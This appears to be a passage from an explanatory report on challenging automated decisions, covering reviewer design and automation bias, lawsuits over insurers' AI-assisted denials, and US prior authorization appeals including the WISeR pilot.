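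| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A compulsory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and past decisions |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on the record | Compulsory correction |

Stewart argues that most laws and research on explaining AI address only the first failure. The borrower with the vague notice faces the second, because she can't test the reason she was given, even though it may satisfy Regulation B.

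Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who got at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, counting settlements of $50,000 or more as successes. Those without access succeeded in only one of 11 cases, California's mass lockout of unemployment claimants, which the state reversed under public and political pressure. In four of the failed cases, the challenger had received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

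These figures can't show that access helps challengers win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may both obtain evidence and win because it is strong. Stewart, who did all the coding alone, recorded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims stayed general. A claim could therefore be placed in the no-access group because it was weak. That group is also tiny, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether it contains 10 failures or 12. These weaknesses don't affect the list of five failures, which sorts problems into types without estimating how common each one is.

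### What can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They begin with counterfactual explanations, such as one showing that the model refuses an applicant with an income of $3,990 but approves an otherwise identical one with $4,000. If two such similar people ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. They prove that, under this assumption, a counterfactual establishes only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. The assumption may also be wrong, since a lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

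They prove similar limits for two other popular tools. LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs around one case. It might show, counterintuitively, that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. Under the theorem's conditions, the system's estimate is then wrong for some similar case, but the error may not affect any decision. Anchors finds conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. If those conditions conflict with a person's view of what should be sufficient, this again indicates only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

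They then describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

The first is wrong data. If the borrower proves that her payments are $1,450 and the model approves her on that figure, the lender can uphold the refusal only if it distrusts its own model. The patient whose hospital file contained her dog's prescriptions also had evidence that her data were wrong.

The second is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different results for the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. If she should be approved, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if she should be refused, 30% are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.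 This result assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Even then, the lender still has to decide how high a probability of error should undo a refusal.

The third is evidence that the model didn't have. A student whose essay software flags for cheating might have handwritten notes and a version history. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Even if the model made the best possible use of its data, a person who knows more should be able to reach a different answer. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who uses the extra information makes, on average, no more mistakes than one who ignores it.

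Reviewers are imperfect, and lenders rarely have a model that can process whatever an applicant sends in, so somebody has to judge how much it matters. Applicants will send evidence that helps them, such as the contract for a better job, but probably won't mention that they are about to lose their job. A reviewer should therefore ask for missing documents as well as read the ones that arrive. These problems call for care, but they don't justify refusing to look at new evidence. A review that only runs the same data through the same model again can't correct an error caused by missing information.

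Freiesleben and colleagues also interpret the GDPR to mean that people in the EU may already have legal rights to such evidence, because it lets them express their point of view and requires reasonable steps against inaccurate data. The CJEU did not go as far as ordering Dun & Bradstreet to let CK test its model or compare it with others.

### How far counterfactuals support a challenge

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, provided they are well chosen. They argue that a job candidate has grounds to demand a review if an employer's model would have selected him for an interview had he been white, even if a smaller change, such as another year's experience, would also have been enough.

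Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two papers use different tests. Huang and Grote look for evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues look for enough evidence to overturn the decision, and they deliberately leave discrimination aside. An organisation could accept both views by opening a review when a counterfactual looks suspicious but requiring more evidence before reversing the decision.

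Huang and Grote seem to differ from Freiesleben and colleagues over how much a doubtful pattern in the model proves. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case makes too much iron the likelier problem. Huang and Grote treat the flawed pattern as evidence that the model is wrong about him. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a signal very weak, because most models are wrong somewhere near most people. Their argument is stronger, since a vegan without thalassemia would receive the same counterfactual and might well be at high risk. Yaojun's diagnosis is what shows that the prediction is wrong, and the counterfactual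 is useful because he can see from it that the diagnosis is worth mentioning.

Huang and Grote also accept that people may never receive the counterfactual they need. An employer that wants to avoid trouble can choose a harmless one to disclose. Giving people every counterfactual soon becomes impractical, because characteristics also have to be tested in combination. A model might treat a candidate differently only if the candidate were both white and male, for example. Three suspect characteristics have seven combinations to check, and ten have 1,023.

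All three papers therefore propose letting people query the model themselves. Under Stewart's proposal, a person could request access within 30 days of a refusal and test up to 50 variations of their application on the version of the model that made the decision. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant, Maria, who scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but the result would not automatically reverse the decision.

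None of the papers tests such a scheme on real applicants. Unlimited questions could expose other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model, and a company could program its system to behave better during tests. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives. Huang and Grote doubt that most people would know what to ask and suggest providing case workers to help them, which would cost more.

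Huang and Grote point to a much simpler remedy for wrong data. The bank can show applicants the record it holds, ask them to confirm that it is correct and current, and rerun the application if they find a mistake. A lender that did this before deciding would have learned about the car loan without refusing anyone.

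## Giving human reviewers real power to reverse a decision

The borrower's letter from her car lender helps only if the loan officer who receives it can change the decision. A lender can appoint a loan officer to review refusals and publish the officer's phone number, yet nearly every refusal may stand because the officer can't change the system's result or has no time to read what people send. The patient whose file contained her dog's prescriptions did reach qualified doctors, but they were afraid to act.

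### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs authority to decide, the full file, competence, time, independence from the first decision, and protection from being penalised for disagreeing. Organisations seldom admit that one of these is missing, but an auditor can often find the gap in their records.

| What is missing | What an auditor may find |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Reviewers recommend reversals that never take effect |
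| The full file | Reviewers close cases without opening the documents people sent, and never ask for more |
| Competence | Written reasons repeat the system's output, and similar cases get different answers from different reviewers |
| Time | Decisions take less time than reading the file would, or many share a timestamp |
| Independence | The same name is on the refusal and the review, or outside appeals reverse far more cases than internal ones |
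| Protection from penalties | Reversals drop after a new performance target, or only a few senior people make them |

These patterns are reasons to investigate, but they don't prove anything on their own. Some errors take only seconds to spot. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud.

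Reviewers can also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. In another of the guide's examples, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change it. Sometimes reviewers have no authority at all. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

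Reviewers who have the authority to reverse a decision may still leave it in place if they fear punishment. When Poland's public employment offices introduced a system that profiled unemployed people, the staff handbook said that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the system, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Organisations need to record overrides to learn from them. The problem in Poland was that staff faced questions only when they corrected a profile, so leaving an error in place was safer for them.

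Letting reviewers see the full file matters legally as well as practically. If a reviewer can consider only the data the algorithm used, the review may not count as meaningful human involvement. The decision could still be "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a person approved it.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject of a decision and the system that produced it. A nurse who reviews insurance refusals, for example, has to understand the treatment and have a general idea of how the software reaches its results and how often it is wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests using a team if one person can't know enough about both.

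Simple arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time. If a file takes 20 minutes to read and a reviewer has seven hours a day, she can review 21 files. If her manager expects 60, she has seven minutes for each, so she must either skim them all or read 21 properly and approve the other 39 unread. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other duties while they are reviewing.

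### Automation bias

A reviewer with all of this can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it adequately.

EDPS describes an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate, even though they were specialists with the images in front of them.

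Insurance reviewers read paperwork rather than mammograms, so the size of the effect may differ. AI systems have also improved since 2023, but reviewers may not be any better at catching a more accurate system's remaining errors, because someone who has correctly agreed with the last 200 outputs has little reason to check the next one closely.

Part of the problem is anchoring, the tendency to use the first piece of information as a reference point for everything after it. A reviewer who sees a red fraud score first will read the bank statements differently from one who starts with the statements. Research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that people were more likely to judge something a risk when they could see an algorithm's risk score.

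The opposite mistake, algorithmic aversion, is to distrust a system that is more accurate than the person checking it. A bank reviewer with that habit will release some frozen accounts to thieves. The aim is therefore for reviewers to override the right cases, and an organisation can't tell whether they do just by counting overrides. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that an override rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that its reviewers rely on it too much.

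One way to tell the difference is to plant errors, which both European regulators recommend as long as the test cases don't affect real people. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 refusals and reverses five. Her employer also slips in 20 fake refusals that are definitely wrong, and she catches four, or 20%. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the fake ones, her five reversals suggest that about 5 / 0.2 = 25 of the real refusals were wrong and that she missed about 20 of them. If she had caught 19 of the 20 fakes, the same five reversals would suggest that she had found nearly all the wrong refusals. Twenty test cases give only a rough estimate, and the calculation assumes that her five reversals were correct, but it is far more informative than the override rate alone.

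### Designing the reviewer's screen and procedure

The simplest defence against anchoring is to hide the system's output until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional view. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes something similar as a test, in which reviewers decide several cases before the algorithm gives any input and the organisation compares the results.

Reviewers can see the score after forming their own view. EDPS wants systems to display a confidence score, which estimates how certain the system is of its output, and a reviewer can make good use of it at that point. Fraud warnings can also come later. For example, a trusted referee under the US identity standard could look at the applicant's documents before reading the summary of a failed fraud check.

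The result itself is harder to hide on a review route, because a reviewer who sees only refusals knows what the system decided. An organisation can mix in some approvals, much as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding random people whom the algorithm did not select. The reviewer then can't assume that the system flagged everyone she sees.

A second reviewer may help, depending on what happens when the two disagree. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as withdrawing someone's funds, and that the organisation set out in advance how to break a tie. As a made-up example, suppose that each reviewer misses 40% of wrongful refusals and mistakenly reverses 5% of correct ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

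| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals that stay in place | Correct refusals reversed by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% |
| Two, and either can reverse | 16% | about 10% |
| Two, and both must agree to reverse | 64% | 0.25% |

Under the last rule, adding a reviewer leaves more people wrongly blocked. That rule might suit an account that a thief could empty in minutes, but not an insulin refill. The insurer could instead approve the refill as soon as the first reviewer reverses the refusal, and send only upheld refusals to the second.

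The calculation also depends on the second reviewer not knowing what the first one decided. If she sees that decision and goes along with it, 40% of wrongful refusals still stand. Even if she doesn't see it, two people who have seen the same red score are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit will be smaller than in the table.

Paperwork can also push reviewers towards agreement. DLA Piper warns that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. If an override takes a ten-minute form and agreement takes one click, a reviewer who is behind on her quota has an incentive to agree. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. A form could require an equally short explanation for either decision, including at least one fact from the person's own documents. Some reviewers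 would paste the same sentence every time, but an auditor could easily find that.

Overriding decisions one at a time is a slow way to deal with an error that affects many people. Someone who finds a pet's prescriptions in one patient's history should suspect similar errors in other patients' records. The EDPS therefore recommends that staff be able to pause the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risking reprisals.

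None of this guidance binds private insurers or banks. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The Dutch guide quoted here is the consultation draft of March 2025. The final version, published in July, still covers workloads, authority to override and the monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Organisations that commented on the draft had asked what reviewers can do when they doubt an algorithm, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

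### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. It surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. Many allow a government body to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

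Green first objects that the condition doesn't work, because he reads the research on how people interact with algorithms as showing that they can't reliably do what these policies require. His second objection follows from the first. An agency would normally have to defend its use of a doubtful algorithm, but once it adds a human overseer, it can present the algorithm as safe without fixing it. If someone suffers, the blame falls on the junior employee who approved the output.

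He proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The EDPS accepts much of this. In its checklist, it warns that oversight is no "silver bullet", and that an organisation should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. But the EDPS also holds that how well oversight works depends on its design, so a well-designed version may succeed where a token one fails. Green could reply that listing sensible features does not show that they work. The mammogram experiment provides evidence of the problem but does not test a solution. An organisation that relies on the EDPS's answer should therefore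 run the planted-error test and publish the result.

Another reply is that Green is writing only about human oversight in a narrow sense, meaning a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output. The overseer has to work out which of many outputs are wrong, usually from the same data the algorithm had. In an appeal, the person who was refused has already picked out the case and may bring new evidence. California's appeals board reversed most of the unemployment decisions it heard, which would be hard to explain if people couldn't correct such decisions. Green's first objection is therefore much stronger against human sign-off before a refusal than against a proper appeal.

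Green's second objection applies to both. An insurer can use its appeals desk to justify keeping an automated system that wrongly denies thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal. If the desk reverses most of the denials it reviews, that is a reason for the insurer to examine the system. Green objects to treating the presence of human reviewers as sufficient, but he doesn't want to remove them and let algorithms decide alone.

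### Cigna's batch denials

Two US insurers are defending lawsuits over what their human reviewers did. The first case, against Cigna, concerns how quickly its doctors rejected claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal documents and former executives' accounts to report that the doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

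The lawsuit concerns a Cigna system called PxDx. The complaint alleges that PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so if the allegation is right, PxDx made the decisions automatically and the doctors only signed them.

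Cigna says it never uses AI to deny claims or care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Even if that is true, a doctor could still use other software to issue every denial without reading anything. A better defence would be that the refusals depended on facts no medical record could change, such as the plan never covering a service, because a doctor would add little by reading those files. But if a refusal depends on whether the patient needed the treatment, the doctor has to read the file to find out.

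On 30 October 2026, the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case.

### naviHealth's nH Predict

The second case concerns targets. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group.

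The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care, breaking its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions.

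HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the tool estimated 20 days for each of an employee's 50 patients, the total would be 1,000 days. If the target applied to that total, she could exceed it by only ten days, and one patient who needed two extra weeks would put her over the limit.

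UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. It calls nH Predict a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan. Care coordinators, whom the company describes as mostly nurses and therapists, use the tool and may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, a physician reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians work for naviHealth.

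Both accounts could be partly true. A coordinator who can't deny anything can still decide when to send a patient's case to a physician. If her job depends on keeping to the tool's estimate, she has a reason to send the case when the estimated days run out, even if she would otherwise have approved another week. The physician then makes a real decision, but about a case that was sent because of the estimate. The court has not yet weighed the evidence on whether, or how often, this happened.

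The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate, is misleading. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. Still, if physicians do examine each case before a denial, UnitedHealth needs to explain why so many appealed denials are reversed. One possible reason is new evidence submitted on appeal.

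A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, as noted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so we can't tell from the increase how much the software contributed.

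That order, from March 2026, should produce better evidence. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but it does not have to hand over the source code. It must also disclose its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool, which it had argued were irrelevant, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators and physicians. The court did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

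The case has moved slowly since then. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a filed-rate defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This defence limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. When HEALTH CARE un-covered reviewed the case that autumn, the court had not yet certified a class.

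### How a system can shape denials without issuing any

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that such statements are technically true but incomplete, because the software determines which requests a clinician sees. Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who often have disputes with insurers, but her point doesn't depend on taking their side.

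A hypothetical insurer has two groups of 1,000 patients. In each group, 900 requests meet the rules and 100 do not. The software approves every request in the first group and sends every request in the second to doctors, who get 90% of cases right. The doctors correctly deny 90 of the 100 requests that don't meet the rules and wrongly deny 90 of the 900 that do.

The software has denied nobody, and a doctor has reviewed every denial. Yet all 90 wrongful denials are in the second group, whose requests were no weaker than those in the first. If doctors also become suspicious of flagged cases, and wrongly deny 20% of the good requests instead of 10%, the number rises to 180. An audit of the denials alone would not reveal the difference between the groups, because the first group has no denials.

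Automatic approvals are still worth having because they spare patients a wait and leave clinicians more time for difficult cases. But the insurer has to check whether the software is sending the right cases for review. It can add a random sample of unflagged requests to the ones doctors review, without telling them which ones the software flagged. If the doctors deny flagged and unflagged requests at about the same rate, the software is selecting cases badly. Sutter wants insurers to publish the factors their software uses, and to report approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests the software sends to clinicians and for the rest. Medicare itself is using AI to help screen requests in its WISeR pilot.

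The Dutch regulator applies similar reasoning to public authorities that use software to select people for investigation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advises that an authority must examine the risk of discrimination before it starts and reassess it periodically. A person must then meaningfully assess the cases that the software selects. Examining the risk beforehand matters because even a careful official sees only the people the software selected.

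### What a clinician-denial law would detect

Some US states now require a clinician to make medical-necessity denials. California's SB 1120 bars a health plan's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issue must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment.

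An insurer whose software refused care with no clinician involved would violate both laws. Batch signing would also violate the substance of either law, but it is harder to detect because an inspector who checked only for a doctor's name would find one on every denial. To detect it, the inspector would need a log of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

Even a closer inspection could miss targets like the one reported at naviHealth. A physician might read every file and decide honestly, while coordinators under pressure sent up cases they would otherwise have approved. To detect this, an inspector would have to look at the coordinators' performance reviews, which the Minnesota plaintiffs had to go to court to obtain. To detect biased selection, the inspector would need the denial rates of flagged and unflagged requests. California's ban on delay may do slightly more than Arizona's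 rule to address biased selection, if the software leaves flagged patients waiting while others are approved immediately.

State laws may not help patients like Lokken, who had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides Medicare benefits. The Minnesota court held that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The contract claims survived because they were based on UnitedHealth's own statement about who makes its decisions. A patient whose plan documents contained no such promise would have a much harder time bringing the same claim.

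## How clinicians challenge an insurer's denial

A clinician in the United States usually cannot override a patient's insurer. She can recommend an operation and explain why the patient needs it, but the insurer decides whether to pay, and most patients can't afford an operation otherwise. She can, however, get someone else inside or outside the insurance company to reverse the refusal.

Most of these disputes concern prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment. Federal law bars health plans from requiring it for emergency care, so a patient in immediate danger can be treated in the emergency department without it. Patients who are not yet in immediate danger, even if they will be within a week, can only have the denial reviewed.

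### The steps in order

| Step | Who decides | What the clinician sends | Time limit for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and resubmit | The insurer's reviewers | The missing document or corrected code | Usually the same as for a new request |
| Peer-to-peer call | A doctor working for the insurer | A spoken case, with the records to hand | Mostly up to the insurer |
| Internal appeal | Someone at the insurer who did not make the first decision | A letter, the records and the coverage rule | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
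| External review | An independent reviewer or a state hearing officer | The same file and any new evidence | Depends on the plan |

Before challenging a denial, a clinician has to find out why the insurer refused. If a scan was missing, she should send it. If the plan excludes the treatment, she has to show that the exclusion doesn't apply, and a letter about how ill the patient is won't help. If the insurer says that this patient doesn't need a treatment it normally covers, she should make a medical argument that answers the insurer's written criteria point by point.

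The type of refusal can also determine whether a clinic must send a new request or resubmit the old one, and a clinic that confuses the two can lose days. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, contains the rules for contractors in WISeR, a pilot programme that brought prior authorization to some Medicare treatments in six states in 2026. A "dismissal" means that nobody assessed the medical case, perhaps because the patient's Medicare number was wrong, and the clinic must send a new request. A "non-affirmation" means that the request failed review, and the clinic must resubmit it with the tracking number of the first attempt.

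Resubmitting can be the quickest remedy, partly because the insurer can approve the new version without anyone overruling a colleague. It works best when the clinician can identify exactly what was missing.

A peer-to-peer call with the insurer's doctor lets the treating clinician explain something missing from the records, such as why the usual treatment failed for this patient. The call can reverse the denial only if the insurer's doctor has the authority to approve the treatment. Before setting aside an hour, the clinician should ask whether that doctor has this authority and what their specialty is.

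WISeR has unusually detailed rules for these calls. The contractor must provide a clinician with specialty expertise in the patient's condition, try to fit the treating clinician's schedule, and give a usable decision within 24 hours of the call. Clinicians can get a call only as part of a resubmission. Because reviewers should rely mainly on Medicare's coverage rules and may consult medical societies' guidelines if they need more clarity, a surgeon makes a stronger case by starting with the coverage rules.

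A physician's call with a qualified peer reviewer does little for the patient if the first available appointment is two weeks away. According to Healthcare Dive, 31 House Democrats asked CMS in 2026 how long physicians wait for these calls and how many denials the calls reverse.

### Four kinds of plan

A patient's appeal rights depend on the type of insurance. Besides Medicare Advantage, the main types are Medicaid managed care plans, which states pay to cover people with low incomes; marketplace plans, which individuals buy through exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act; and employer plans. Federal rules generally give all four up to 30 days to decide an internal appeal about treatment the patient has not yet had, or 72 hours if the appeal is urgent, but the rules for the steps before and after that decision differ by type.

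| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Marketplace | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to file an internal appeal | 65 days | 60 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Who looks at the case next | An independent reviewer hired by Medicare | A state hearing officer (some states also offer an independent medical review) | An independent review organisation | An independent review organisation |
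| How the case gets there | The plan must send it | The patient asks | The patient asks within four months | The patient asks within four months |
| Time for a standard decision | 30 days | Generally 90 days, including the plan's own appeal | 45 days | 45 days |

Only Medicare Advantage plans must send every denial they uphold to outside review. Under other plans, a patient who has already been refused twice must ask a third time. Some older marketplace-style and employer plans are exempt from external review. Where it is available, it generally covers medical judgments, not every dispute about what a plan includes. State insurance law mostly doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so a state rule that only clinicians may deny care probably won't protect those workers.

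A clinician's right to appeal for a patient depends on the type of insurance. She can file a pre-treatment appeal for a Medicare Advantage patient herself, but needs written consent to appeal for a Medicaid patient. In an urgent case, an employer plan must let a clinician who knows the patient's condition act for the patient.

If a Medicaid managed care plan cuts short a treatment it had approved, such as home nursing, the patient can generally keep receiving it during the appeal, provided that the original approval hasn't expired and the patient asks in time, usually within ten days. A patient who loses the appeal may have to repay the cost. This protection doesn't apply to someone who has never received the treatment.

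### The 2024 prior authorization rule

A federal rule, CMS-0057-F, published in February 2024, should make the first step easier. Since January 2026, it has required the plans it covers to give a specific reason when they deny a request. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans must also decide standard requests within seven calendar days instead of 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. Plans can still extend some of these deadlines, for example to obtain more records.

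The rule leaves out a lot of people because it doesn't cover employer plans. It doesn't cover prescription drugs either. Marketplace plans on the federal exchange have to give specific reasons for a denial but don't have to meet the new time limits. By June 2026, CMS had proposed expanding the rule, and WEDI, a health data industry group that generally supported the rule, was commenting on the proposal (WEDI, 2026).

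The rule also does not shorten appeals. A patient may now get a refusal in seven days instead of 14 and then wait 30 more for the plan to reconsider. The specific reason for the refusal could save more time than the shorter deadline if the clinic can use it to fix the request without an appeal.

### An urgent case, hour by hour

This case is invented, but the federal time limits it uses are real. A man with a Medicare Advantage plan has a blocked artery in his leg and a wound on his foot. The plan's denial arrives on Monday at 9 am. His surgeon expects him to lose toes unless she reopens the artery within 144 hours of the denial. The hospital needs 24 hours to prepare after the plan approves, so she needs approval within 120 hours.

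| Hour | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (Monday, 9 am) | The plan refuses because it has no record of a blood-flow test |
| 3 | A nurse finds the result at another hospital and sends it to the plan |
| 4 | The surgeon asks for a peer-to-peer call and files an expedited appeal |
| 28 (Tuesday, 1 pm) | The plan's doctor takes the call but can't reverse a refusal that is under appeal |
| 76 (Thursday, 1 pm) | The plan must decide the appeal |
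| 100 (Friday, 1 pm) | If the plan upholds its refusal, it must have sent the file to the outside reviewer |
| 172 (Monday, 1 pm) | The outside reviewer must decide |

The expedited appeal saves the patient's toes if the plan reverses its refusal, because the surgeon can then operate by hour 100. A standard appeal could take 720 hours (30 days). A Medicare Advantage plan must expedite the appeal when a physician says that waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health, but it can refuse the same request from a patient. The surgeon's statement can therefore shorten the wait by up to 27 days.

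It fails if the plan upholds the refusal. With preparation time, the operation could happen as late as hour 196, more than two days too late. If he had a marketplace or employer plan, he could request an expedited external review at the same time as the internal appeal and might have an independent answer by about Thursday afternoon. Under Medicare Advantage, external review is automatic but starts only after the plan finishes its own review.

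The surgeon was also right to appeal without waiting for the call. She had to file by 9 am on Wednesday to get an answer by hour 120. If she had waited for a call on Wednesday afternoon, she would have missed that deadline. If the patient's wound suddenly gets worse, he should go to the emergency department, whatever stage the appeal has reached.

Some patients can't wait the 72 hours allowed for an expedited appeal. The woman with a 48-hour supply of insulin would run out a day before the deadline, so she still needs an emergency supply.

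### How WISeR works

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS assigned each state to one private company and encouraged the companies to use AI in their reviews. The pilot runs through 2031 and covers 13 types of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

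CMS had reason to worry about the cost of some of these treatments. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from KFF, a health policy research group, showing that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on all 13 types nationwide in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, and average spending each time a patient received them had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. The other 12 types together cost about $2 billion. The financial case for checking skin substitutes is therefore much stronger than for checking spinal injections, the most common treatment on the list.

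Under CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026), a clinic can ask for approval before treating a patient or treat first and submit a claim. If it asks first, the company reviewing the request is supposed to answer within three calendar days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. If it treats first, the same company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the clinic has 45 days to send the records. Treating first lets a clinician act at once, but she may not be paid for the treatment.

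If the company refuses a request, the clinic can resubmit it as many times as it likes. But the clinic can't appeal the refusal, because Medicare doesn't count a refusal as a decision on a claim, according to the accounting firm Blue & Co. To get an appeal, the clinic has to treat the patient, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and then challenge that denial. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, gives clinics the same instructions. Few clinics will implant an expensive device on those terms, so for most patients, the practical way to get a review is for the clinic to ask the same company again.

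### Paying contractors for refusals

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse requests or claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for refusing a request starts from Medicare's average spending on that treatment in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's quality score, which reflects the company's accuracy and punctuality.

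CMS argues that this design discourages wrongful refusals. A company gets only one payment per patient for each treatment, however many times the clinic resubmits, and pays for every review itself. It loses that payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, so it loses money on any refusal the clinic gets overturned.

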